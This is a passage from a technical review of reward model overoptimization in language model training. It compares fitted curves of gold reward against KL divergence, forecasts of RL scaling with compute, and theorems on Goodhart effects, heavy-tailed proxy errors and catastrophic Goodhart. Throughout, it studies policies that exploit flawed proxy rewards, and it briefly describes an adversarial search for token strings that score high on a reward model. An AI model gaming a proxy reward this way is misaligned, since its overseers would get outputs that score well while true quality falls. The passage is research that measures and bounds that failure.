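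The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, and the logarithmic form fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A parabola in KL is symmetric about its peak, so this result suggests that the real curve rises steeply and falls slowly. A quadratic in d also has that shape when plotted against KL, which would explain why it fitted about as well as the logarithmic form. The experiment therefore supports using d rather than KL as the variable, but it leaves open whether γ is nearer 0 or 1, which greatly affects predictions far beyond the measured range.

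Neither fit can hold far beyond the measured range, because a win rate must lie between 0 and 1 and both formulas give negative values past their zero crossings. They also give a win rate of zero at d = 0, although a model that has had only supervised training will win some comparisons.

The fits disagree partly because they can use different vertical scales. A win rate w can be converted to a score, log(w/(1 − w)), which has no upper or lower limit. Between win rates of 30 and 70 percent, the score is almost linear in w, staying within 0.05 of 4(w − 0.5), so a formula that fits win rates in that range will fit the converted scores nearly as well. Far from that range the two fits contradict each other, because a score of −13 still corresponds to a tiny chance of winning, while a win rate of −13 is impossible.

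### The same problem in forecasts from compute

Researchers who try to predict the results of reinforcement learning from the amount of computation must also decide which formula to trust beyond their data, and some have tested their predictions by extending the runs. In this work a program usually checks each answer, so there is no learned proxy to overoptimize. The horizontal axis is GPU-hours or training steps instead of KL, and the curves rise instead of falling.

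Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a finite ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate on held-out problems when the run continued to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000.

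Khatri and colleagues also fitted the power law normally used for pretraining, A − D/C^B, to the same 8-billion-parameter run. Fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect pass rate. Fitted between 5,000 and 50,000, it gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, close to the real plateau, which they put near 0.65. At high compute the sigmoid turns into a power law with D = (A − R₀)C_mid^B, so the two formulas differ mainly in the early part of the curve, yet that was enough to move the predicted ceiling from 0.645 to 1.0. The power law found the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

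Khatri and colleagues report that the sigmoid extrapolates well for stable training recipes, but several of the recipes they tried were not stable. Their baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the training system had to cut off more than a tenth of the responses for being too long. A curve fitted only to data from before that point would not show the breakdown.

Many runs are too short to show a plateau. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess puzzles and concluded that the ceiling of a sigmoid cannot be identified reliably without runs that reach saturation. They instead fitted a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. This law has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts that a model solves more than 100 percent of the puzzles, and they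 use it only as a local approximation.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a sigmoid and a log-linear law on two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics problems alone and one on mathematics plus some coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute.

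Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and log-linear laws were often almost indistinguishable. Across two training mixtures and five benchmarks, R² (the share of variation a fit explains) ranged from 0.861 to 0.987 for the sigmoid and from 0.845 to 0.982 for the log-linear law. The log-linear law had the higher R² in three of the ten cases, even though it has two adjustable constants and the sigmoid has three. The gap in R² never exceeded 0.036 and was small in most cases, much as it was between √log M and log M in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues.

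The two runs used the same starting model and training algorithm, but which law was more accurate after step 200 depended on the training data. The model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely. The model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the sigmoid was more accurate on mathematics and planning benchmarks and on the average score, while the log-linear law predicted too much improvement. Predictions for mathematics held up well to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

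The sigmoid and log-linear laws fit the measured scores almost equally well, with R² values of 0.987 and 0.981, but they diverge widely in the long run. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained on mathematics and code went from 14.3 percent to 46.2 percent in 200 steps. The sigmoid fitted to those scores has a ceiling of 46.6 percent, so it predicts almost no further gain. The log-linear law adds 6.6 points for every doubling of compute and would pass 100 percent at roughly 300 times the fitted compute.

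The ceiling can also depend on how the researcher measures compute. For the same model on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the sigmoid has a ceiling of 48.5 percent when plotted against GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when plotted against training steps. The model trained on mathematics alone gained only about six points on this benchmark, from 29.4 to 35.3 percent, but its fitted ceiling is 100 percent, the highest value the fitting procedure allows. Its halfway point is at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times further than the data extend. Cheng and colleagues warn that the fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits.

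Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit. In a simplified model of training, the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of picking a valid strategy. They prove that if this probability rises from a to b over the fitted part of the run, both the sigmoid and the log-linear law approximate the reward with an error that shrinks at least as fast as (b − a)² as the window narrows. Halving the window cuts the guaranteed error to about a quarter. Either law should therefore fit closely over a short window, even though only the sigmoid has a ceiling. The proof covers a single training prompt and assumes that the ability to carry out a strategy has stopped changing, so real training may depart from it. The logic carries over to gold reward and KL, where forms that are nearly the same close to the peak differ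 by a factor of six at a hundred times the peak KL.

All of these successful forecasts cover roughly a two- to threefold increase in compute. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, extending a run from step 200 to step 350 multiplies KL by only about three.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws that predict the best training settings, the model and data sizes, and the resulting performance from total compute, then tested them at ten to a hundred times more compute. The laws were accurate in Craftax, a survival game used as a benchmark, but the best achievable performance at each level of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. The study therefore argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

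## What theory says about the limit of strong optimization

The data don't determine the curve at very large KL, so any prediction there depends on an assumption about how the proxy goes wrong. Several theoretical papers derive a limit from such an assumption. Depending on the assumption, gold reward grows without bound, levels off, returns to the initial policy's level, or falls below it. None of these papers derives either fitted form.

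Some of the papers model the proxy reward as the gold reward R plus an error X. Their theorems describe what happens to R as optimization increases R + X.

### Growth like the square root of KL

The σ√(2K) bound on the gain in gold reward, which Aouad and colleagues prove, follows from an inequality about KL divergence. Take any function f that assigns a number to each response. For every policy at KL divergence K from the initial one,

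(average of f under the policy) ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the initial policy).

The proof uses a reweighted policy, formed by multiplying each response's initial probability by e^f and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The right-hand side of the inequality minus the left-hand side equals the KL divergence from the optimized policy to the reweighted one, which is never negative.

Now let f = tR, where t is any positive number. If gold reward under the initial policy is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(tR) is e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing the inequality by t gives

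gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2). So

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit is 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats and 45 at 1,000 nats. To reach it, a policy has to optimize the gold reward itself, multiplying each response's probability by e^(tR) (exponential tilting). Since −R is normal too, the same argument limits losses to σ√(2K), but both fitted forms eventually give larger losses.

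If the policy tilts toward the proxy and the two rewards are jointly normal, the gain is ρσ√(2K), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the initial policy. A worse proxy gives a flatter curve of the same shape, and the pure square-root law holds at every KL.

Real gold scores are only roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had longer tails toward low scores (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22). Four prompts are a small sample, but with this kind of skew a policy could lose more than the normal formula allows. For rewards between 0 and R_max, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound R_max√(K/2). This bound reaches R_max at 2 nats, so at higher KL it adds nothing to the fact that rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

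These inequalities cap the gain but do not guarantee one. Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for their regressional case. If R and X are independent and normal, both with mean 0, the average gold reward of responses with proxy score s is

s · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(X)).

The proof uses the fact that, for jointly normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. This slope is positive whatever the variances, so gold reward must rise whenever proxy reward does. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for noise confined to a small interval. Since their measured gold reward fell, they conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present.

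Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the normal distributions but let the error depend on the gold reward. If a is the variance of the gold reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then the average gold reward of responses above a proxy threshold grows like the threshold times (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes this slope positive because c is at least −√(ab), and −√(ab) is then greater than −a. Without that assumption the slope can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, average gold reward falls by a quarter of a point for each point of proxy reward.

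In that case, however, gold reward falls from the first step of optimization. Joint normality makes the relation between the two rewards linear, so it cannot explain measured curves that rise and then fall, whatever the correlation between the error and the gold reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, among the selected responses, the correlation between proxy and gold reward shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, even while gold reward keeps growing. They call this case benign. So gold reward may still be rising when the proxy no longer ranks the best responses correctly.

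*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that unlimited growth depends on how common extreme values are and does not require normal distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, the normal distribution is light-tailed, and a distribution in which that chance falls like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

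Their Theorem 4 is about the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. If the gold reward R and the proxy's error X are independent and light-tailed, and R has no upper limit, this policy's average gold reward grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. The policy multiplies each response's probability by e^((R+X)/β), which is e^(R/β) times e^(X/β). Because R and X are independent, the second factor changes only the distribution of the error. Average gold reward is therefore the same as if the policy had optimized gold reward directly with the same β. Some of the KL divergence comes from raising the error, so gold reward grows more slowly with KL than it would under direct optimization, but it never falls.

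The argument holds only if the tails are lighter than any exponential, which is a stricter condition than being light-tailed. If the proxy reward has an exponential tail, its average under the tilted policy becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues also prove a version for a policy that samples from the responses above a proxy-reward threshold, with a similar condition on the error.

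Independence is the weaker assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. In their example, the gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except on mediocre responses (gold reward between −1 and 1), where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. Although the error averages zero at every level of gold reward, almost every response with a very high proxy score is a mediocre one with a large error, because those errors reach high values far more often than the gold reward does.

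Kwa and colleagues give the limit of gold reward in this example as 0, but it works out to 1, the top of the mediocre range. A response with a gold reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than one with a lower gold reward. With normal errors, this small difference means that responses near 1 make up almost all of those that pass as the threshold rises. Either way, gold reward stops growing even though every distribution involved is light-tailed.

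### Levelling off when the preference data run out

Growth can also stop because the proxy's training data contain no more information. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, the gain after M comparisons cannot exceed σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the share of responses that can answer the prompt. The limit from K is the inequality derived above. The limit from the data holds because a policy can do no better than return the best of the roughly 2pM suitable responses in the comparisons, and the largest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N).

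This gives a useful KL budget of about log(pM). A policy that stops well short of it misses possible gains, and Aouad and colleagues warn that going far past it risks overoptimization. Each doubling of the data adds only 0.69 nats to the budget, so raising it from 12 to 120 nats would take about 10⁴⁷ times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy whose gain, for large budgets and datasets, is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. It uses the M comparisons on every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses (424 for M = 90,000), which gives a complete ranking of the group. For a budget of K nats, the policy draws about e^K members of the group that fit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one. The upper and lower bounds both keep their form when the labels are noisy, but the constant in the lower bound then depends on the amount of noise.

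Their experiment on data size used proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M fitted the peak gold rewards on 128 new prompts with R² between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with at most about 0.80 for a line in √M and 0.57 for a line in M. Replacing best-of-n with exponential tilting barely changed the results. Flipping a third of the labels lowered R² for the √log M line to about 0.95 or 0.96.

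Plain log M is harder to rule out. It fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies without noise. As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, which is a short range for distinguishing slowly growing functions.

This theory limits the best gain that a given amount of data can support, but it does not describe the decline past the peak. Aouad and colleagues plotted full best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes but fitted their formula only to the peaks. In the theory, the proxy that comes close to the limit scores each response by its average gold reward given all the data. With such a proxy, any policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so stronger optimization can at worst flatten the gold curve. Gold curves fall in practice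 because real proxies overrate some responses.

### Return to the starting level when errors are heavy-tailed

When the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence doesn't limit how high the average proxy reward can be. Kwa and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy.

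The construction takes the responses with proxy scores above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Each scores at least t, so the average proxy score rises by about c or more. The resulting KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(c/(t · F)), where F is the probability that the initial policy gave these responses.

Suppose F = 1/t³ and c = 10. At a threshold of t = 1,000, the policy produces an extreme response 1 percent of the time, and its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The proxy reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, where F = e^(−t), the same procedure gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any very high threshold, and with a normal distribution the KL divergence grows with t.

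Theorem 3 extends this result to language models. A model generates a response token by token, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so token probabilities can reproduce any reweighting of whole responses. If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy has almost the same gold reward. Proxy reward can then be very large while gold reward barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

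The theorems prove only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them, and that in practice proxy reward and KL are more likely to grow together.

Their Theorem 5 bears more directly on strong optimization, because KL grows without limit in it. Here the policy samples from the responses above a proxy threshold that keeps rising. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average gold reward returns to that of the initial policy. (The theorem requires a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, which power laws satisfy.)

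The error's tail falls off so slowly that gold reward hardly affects which responses pass the threshold. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ and the threshold is 100, a response with a gold reward of 2 is only 6 percent more likely to pass than one with a gold reward of 0. At a threshold of 1,000, the difference is 0.6 percent. If gold reward is normally distributed, the selected responses' average gold reward is about 0.03 standard deviations above the starting average at the first threshold (a KL divergence of 14 nats) and about 0.003 above it at the second (21 nats).

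El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless (Theorem 5), from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether the scores from real reward models are heavy-tailed. They tested a reward model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

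They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed to attack language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary responses. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward. Selecting high-scoring responses gains far more at the same KL.

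These results suggest light tails, but they come from only two models, and a search cannot cover every possible text. They also measure the tail of the reward, while the theorems depend on the tail of the error. A light-tailed reward could have a heavy-tailed error, though that would be unusual. A model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many responses, so every reward model has a highest score it can give to them. Its scores can therefore be heavy-tailed only over some range, and a policy optimized strongly enough would reach the end of that range.

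The measurements puzzled Kwa and colleagues, because if the error is light-tailed and independent of gold reward, gold reward should keep growing, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the error probably depends on gold reward, so that the responses the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

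### Falls below the starting level

Gold reward can collapse after one change to the example with the mediocre responses. Suppose the proxy is exact except on bad responses, those with a gold reward between −3 and −2, which make up about 2 percent of the initial policy's output. On these, the proxy has a normal error with standard deviation 2, as before. The policy again samples from the responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold.

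| Proxy threshold | KL (nats) | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 12.6 | −1.6 |
| 6 | 14.8 | −2.2 |

Up to 6.5 nats, gold reward stays close to 1.15√K, so someone who stopped measuring there would report a pure square-root law. By 12.5 nats it is well below its starting level, and it then levels off toward a limit of −2, the top of the bad range. All the distributions are light-tailed and the error averages zero at every level of gold reward, so the collapse comes entirely from where the errors occur.

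Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed example in which gold reward falls to its minimum of 0. Gold reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error tends to be large only when gold reward is small. If the probability density of the error falls like 1/x³, responses with a proxy score above 100 have an average gold reward of about 0.0001. If it falls like 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.000001. A lighter tail makes gold reward fall faster here because an error of a given size then requires an even lower gold reward. They chose this dependence between error and gold reward to show what is possible, and did not estimate it from a real reward model.

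The claim that loss is unbounded goes back to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper's model doesn't include probabilities or KL divergence. The state of the world has several attributes that people value, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the proxy counts only some of them. Theorem 1 states that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts.

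Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the sum of the squares of these four attributes cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the others at 6.4 each, no attribute can go below zero, and the optimizer shifts resources evenly. Total value starts at 18.8, rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, and falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero.

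The loss in this version is finite because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 shows that, under a condition on the trade-offs, optimization ends below any given level of value if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Unbounded loss therefore requires attributes that can get worse without limit.

The condition on trade-offs rules out cases where a gain in one attribute can make up for any loss in another. For example, if two attributes trade one for one and people value them equally, the optimizer can raise one and lower the other forever without changing total value. The proof considers all achievable states above a given level of value. Under the condition, one of these states has the highest proxy score. The optimizer can always beat that score by sacrificing a little more of an omitted attribute, so it ends up in a state that isn't above the given level. Zhuang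 and Hadfield-Menell also show that updating the proxy at regular intervals can avoid the loss. This updating resembles the repeated rounds with fresh reward models.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, which rules out unbounded loss. They compare two baselines. The *contemporary value* is what the best policy earns with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The *primordial value* is what an agent that knows its environment perfectly earns by maximizing a reward function unrelated to those preferences. In their example, an untrained robot falls over and lies still, but a superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images could rearrange the world in disastrous ways. They focus on settings where the primordial value is near 0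 and far below the contemporary value.

Their main theorem is that a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward for a highly capable agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which the agent can bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one whose probability of heads equals the safety threshold and one whose probability of heads is slightly above the primordial value.

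If the coins have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If the highest attainable probability of any outcome, p, is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A dataset of 90,000 comparisons contains at most one bit per comparison, so the theorem rules out safety with that much data if p is below about one in 39,000.

The proof relies on the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be attainable. A proxy that ranks one good outcome first is useless if that outcome is unattainable, so the proxy must identify a good choice for every situation, and each choice requires information. For a chatbot, the situation could be the prompt. If all prompts are equally common, the proxy then needs about 2.3 bits per prompt under the theorem.

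The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about the rewards of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of outcomes share a reward, which can considerably reduce the information required. They argue that the amount would still be impractically large for an agent in a complex environment. For a reward model that generalizes across millions of similar prompts, the bound may be far too pessimistic.

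Another of their theorems covers moderate optimization. Under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information there is a proxy and a strength of KL penalty that let the agent do better than the contemporary value. Together, the theorems describe a rise followed by a fall to a floor below the starting level, much like the example with the bad responses.

### How many times the curve can turn

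For best-of-n, the whole curve depends on the average gold reward at each proxy rank u, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n averages these gold rewards with weights n·uⁿ⁻¹, which shift toward rank 1 as n grows. In the limit, gold reward equals the average gold reward of the responses the proxy ranks highest.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim that a gold-reward curve changes direction at most once. Gold reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the result for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, under both best-of-n and exponential tilting.

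The slope of the best-of-n curve is an average of gold reward multiplied by 1/n + log u, which is negative at low ranks u and positive at high ones. Khalaf and colleagues use a theorem by Samuel Karlin to conclude that the slope changes sign at most once. The theorem implies that averaging a fixed function with weights of this kind cannot add sign changes, but the function here changes with n.

The claim is false without a further condition. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses ranked between 0.6 and 0.9 or between 0.999 and 0.99999, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then 0.30 at n = 1, 0.53 at n = 4, 0.05 at n = 45, 0.94 at n = 5,000 and almost 0 at n = 1,000,000. The curve changes direction three times within 13 nats.

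The result does hold if gold reward rises with proxy rank up to a single peak and falls after it. Such a function minus any constant changes sign at most twice, and the function no longer depends on n, so Karlin's theorem applies. The best-of-n curve therefore crosses any horizontal line at most twice, so it can have only one peak.

The condition is plausible for the average over many prompts, and Khalaf and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall in their experiments. If the condition holds, gold reward cannot recover at a higher KL once it begins to fall. It can still fall by any amount, because the final level depends only on how good the proxy's top-ranked responses are.

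### Assumptions and limits

The table lists the limit of gold reward under each assumption as optimization gets stronger.

| Assumption | Limit of gold reward | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gold reward, any policy | Gain of at most σ√(2K) | Aouad and colleagues |
| Gold reward between 0 and R_max | Gain of at most R_max | Aminian and colleagues |
| Normal gold reward plus independent normal error | Rises in proportion to proxy reward | Gao and colleagues |
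| Independent gold reward and error, both with tails lighter than any exponential; gold reward has no upper limit | Grows without bound | Kwa and colleagues |
| Independent normal gold rewards, known only through M comparisons | Gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) at any KL | Aouad and colleagues |
| Independent heavy-tailed error; gold reward with a lighter tail | Returns to the initial policy's level | Kwa and colleagues |
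| Heavy-tailed error that is large only where gold reward is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Proxy omits attributes that compete for resources | Omitted attributes fall to their floors; loss is unbounded only if the floors can be arbitrarily low | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell |
| Bounded true reward, capable agent, proxy with too little information | Falls below the starting level, toward the primordial value | Marklund and colleagues |
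| Best-of-n, with gold reward single-peaked in proxy rank | Turns at most once and ends at the gold reward of the top-ranked responses | Khalaf and colleagues, with the added condition |

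## How large KL can get and how low gold reward can fall

A real policy writes responses of limited length, and a real scoring model has a lowest score, so every fitted curve must fail at some KL, even though theorems about the limit of optimization let KL grow without bound. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of where this happens.

### KL as surprisal minus entropy

The *surprisal* of a response is the negative logarithm of its probability under the initial policy. A response that the initial policy gives once in 1,000 tries has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Write π for the optimized policy, π₀ for the initial one and y for a response. The definition of KL divergence then splits into two parts:

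KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = [−Σ π(y) log π₀(y)] − [−Σ π(y) log π(y)].

The first bracket is the average surprisal of the optimized policy's responses. The second is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its outputs are and equals zero if it always gives the same response. So

KL = average surprisal − entropy.

In the yes-or-no example, both answers have a surprisal of 0.69 nats. A policy that answers "yes" 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats, which leaves a KL of 0.37. A policy that always answers "yes" has zero entropy, so its KL is the full 0.69.

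KL cannot exceed the average surprisal of the policy's responses, because entropy is never negative. A response's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. So for responses of T tokens, KL cannot exceed T times the largest surprisal of any single token.

This seems to contradict *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), which rejects training a model to maximize its KL from a reference policy, partly because KL is unbounded. A policy can make its KL enormous by concentrating on text to which the reference gives almost no probability. But a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so KL has an upper bound for a fixed reference and a fixed maximum length, though that bound can be very high.

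Suppose responses are 200 tokens long and the initial policy's own text has a surprisal of 1 nat per token. The last column of the table gives the gold reward that the logarithmic form predicts at each KL, using the illustrative curve that reaches its peak of 1 at 25 nats.

| What the optimized policy writes | Surprisal per token (nats) | Entropy per token (nats) | KL (nats) | Predicted gold reward |
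|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical text, half as random as before | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.6 |
| One typical response every time | 1 | 0 | 200 | −0.1 |
| One unusual response, each token with probability 1 in 20 | 3 | 0 | 600 | −2.9 |
| One response, each token with probability 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 0 | 2,300 | −12 |

A policy that keeps to typical text can reach a KL of at most 200 nats, just past the 185 nats where the fitted curve crosses zero. If gold reward followed this curve exactly, such a policy would lose all its gains but end up barely worse than it started. The curve predicts gold reward far below the starting level only at KLs that require less probable text or longer responses.

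The probability of 1 in 100,000 is only an example, since language models can give unlikely tokens much lower probabilities. Kwa and colleagues report the log-probability of one of the 133-token strings that they optimized for a high proxy score. It is −1,339.7 under the Llama 2 chat model, which averages to 10.1 nats per token, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000 for each token. A policy that always produced this string would have a KL of 1,340 nats.

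Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random has an entropy of 10.4 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, its KL is about 2,075 nats lower than the average KL of policies that each output the same random string every time. Very high KL therefore requires a policy to output improbable text with little variation between samples. Long training runs can reduce this variation, because they often lower a policy's entropy.

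### Growth in training steps has to slow down

If gold reward peaks at 25 nats after 1,000 steps and KL keeps growing with the square of the number of steps, KL reaches 200 nats after about 2,800 steps and 2,500 nats after 10,000. If the policy produces only typical 200-token responses, its KL must stop following this trend by step 2,800. Following the trend to step 10,000 would require text less probable than the text in the last row of the table.

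A policy can also raise the maximum KL by writing longer answers. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. Lengthening answers from 200 to 1,000 tokens multiplies every KL value in the table by five.

### What the reported KL leaves out

KL is an average over responses, and a few extreme ones can supply nearly all of it. A policy that gives the 133-token string in 1 percent of its responses and otherwise behaves like the initial policy gets 13.35 nats of KL from that string alone, calculated as 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01). (Kwa and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign before 1,339.7, but their result is right.) If the policy gives the string 7.5 percent of the time, its KL is about 100 nats, even though the other 92.5 percent of its responses have not changed.

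This makes high KL hard to measure. Researchers estimate KL by sampling responses and averaging the log-ratio of the two probabilities. For the 1 percent policy, a sample of 50 responses misses the string about 60 percent of the time, and the estimate is then almost exactly zero. Longer responses also add noise, because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens and its variance grows with length, as *To Reason or to Fabricate* points out.

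Papers also differ in whether they measure KL per token or over the whole response. Kwa and colleagues define KL in their main text as an average over tokens, but their calculation for the optimized string covers the whole response. A value of 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats for a 200-token response, so readers have to convert per-token values before using them in either fitted formula.

The direction of the divergence matters even more, because the ceilings above apply only to the usual direction, which averages over the optimized policy's responses. The reverse divergence averages over the initial policy's responses, and it grows without limit as the optimized policy stops producing them. Youssef Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives best-of-n bounds of log n − (n − 1)/n in the usual direction and n − 1 − log n in the reverse.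 At n = 60,000, these are 10 nats and almost 60,000 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also plots its win rates against an estimate of the reverse divergence and finds the same rise and fall, but these KL values aren't comparable to those in the fitted formulas.

### Long reasoning outputs

Models trained to reason step by step write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports average response lengths for Olmo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 mathematics problems with a limit of 31,744 tokens. Its responses averaged about 4,800 tokens without any prompting trick, and 6,700 when the researchers forced each response to begin with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay".

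At such lengths, small changes per token add up to a large KL. Moving a 50–50 choice to 60–40 gives a KL of about 0.02 nats. If training shifted every token by that much, the KL would be about 135 nats for a 6,700-token response and about 640 nats at the length limit. A reader comparing outputs from before and after training might not notice any difference in style. A policy with short answers would have to abandon normal text to reach the same KL.

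*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their initial versions and finds that the KL per token is largest at the start of the response and then falls sharply. Multiplying the KL of the first few tokens by the length of the response would therefore greatly overestimate the total.

The first few tokens can also matter most for quality. Forcing the "Okay" opening raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on the 500 problems from 41.5 to 76.9 percent. A policy that always uses this opening and otherwise follows the initial policy has a KL equal to the surprisal of the opening. If, for illustration, the initial policy used it in one response out of 1,000, the whole improvement would require 6.9 nats of KL. Small shifts in the other 6,700 tokens could add twenty times as much KL and change accuracy very little.

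A peak measured at 25 nats on short answers is therefore weak evidence of where the peak lies for responses thirty times as long. The formulas might still fit, but α and β would need new measurements. A reasoning model at 500 nats could be well before its peak or well past it.

### Best-of-n runs out of samples

Best-of-n selects among samples from the initial policy, so it can only find text that this policy produces at least occasionally. It needs about 10⁹ samples per prompt to reach a KL of 20 nats, 6 × 10¹⁷ for 40 nats and about 10⁴⁴ for 100. At the speed that Coste and colleagues reported, generating and scoring the samples for 100 nats would take 4 × 10³⁹ GPU-hours per prompt.

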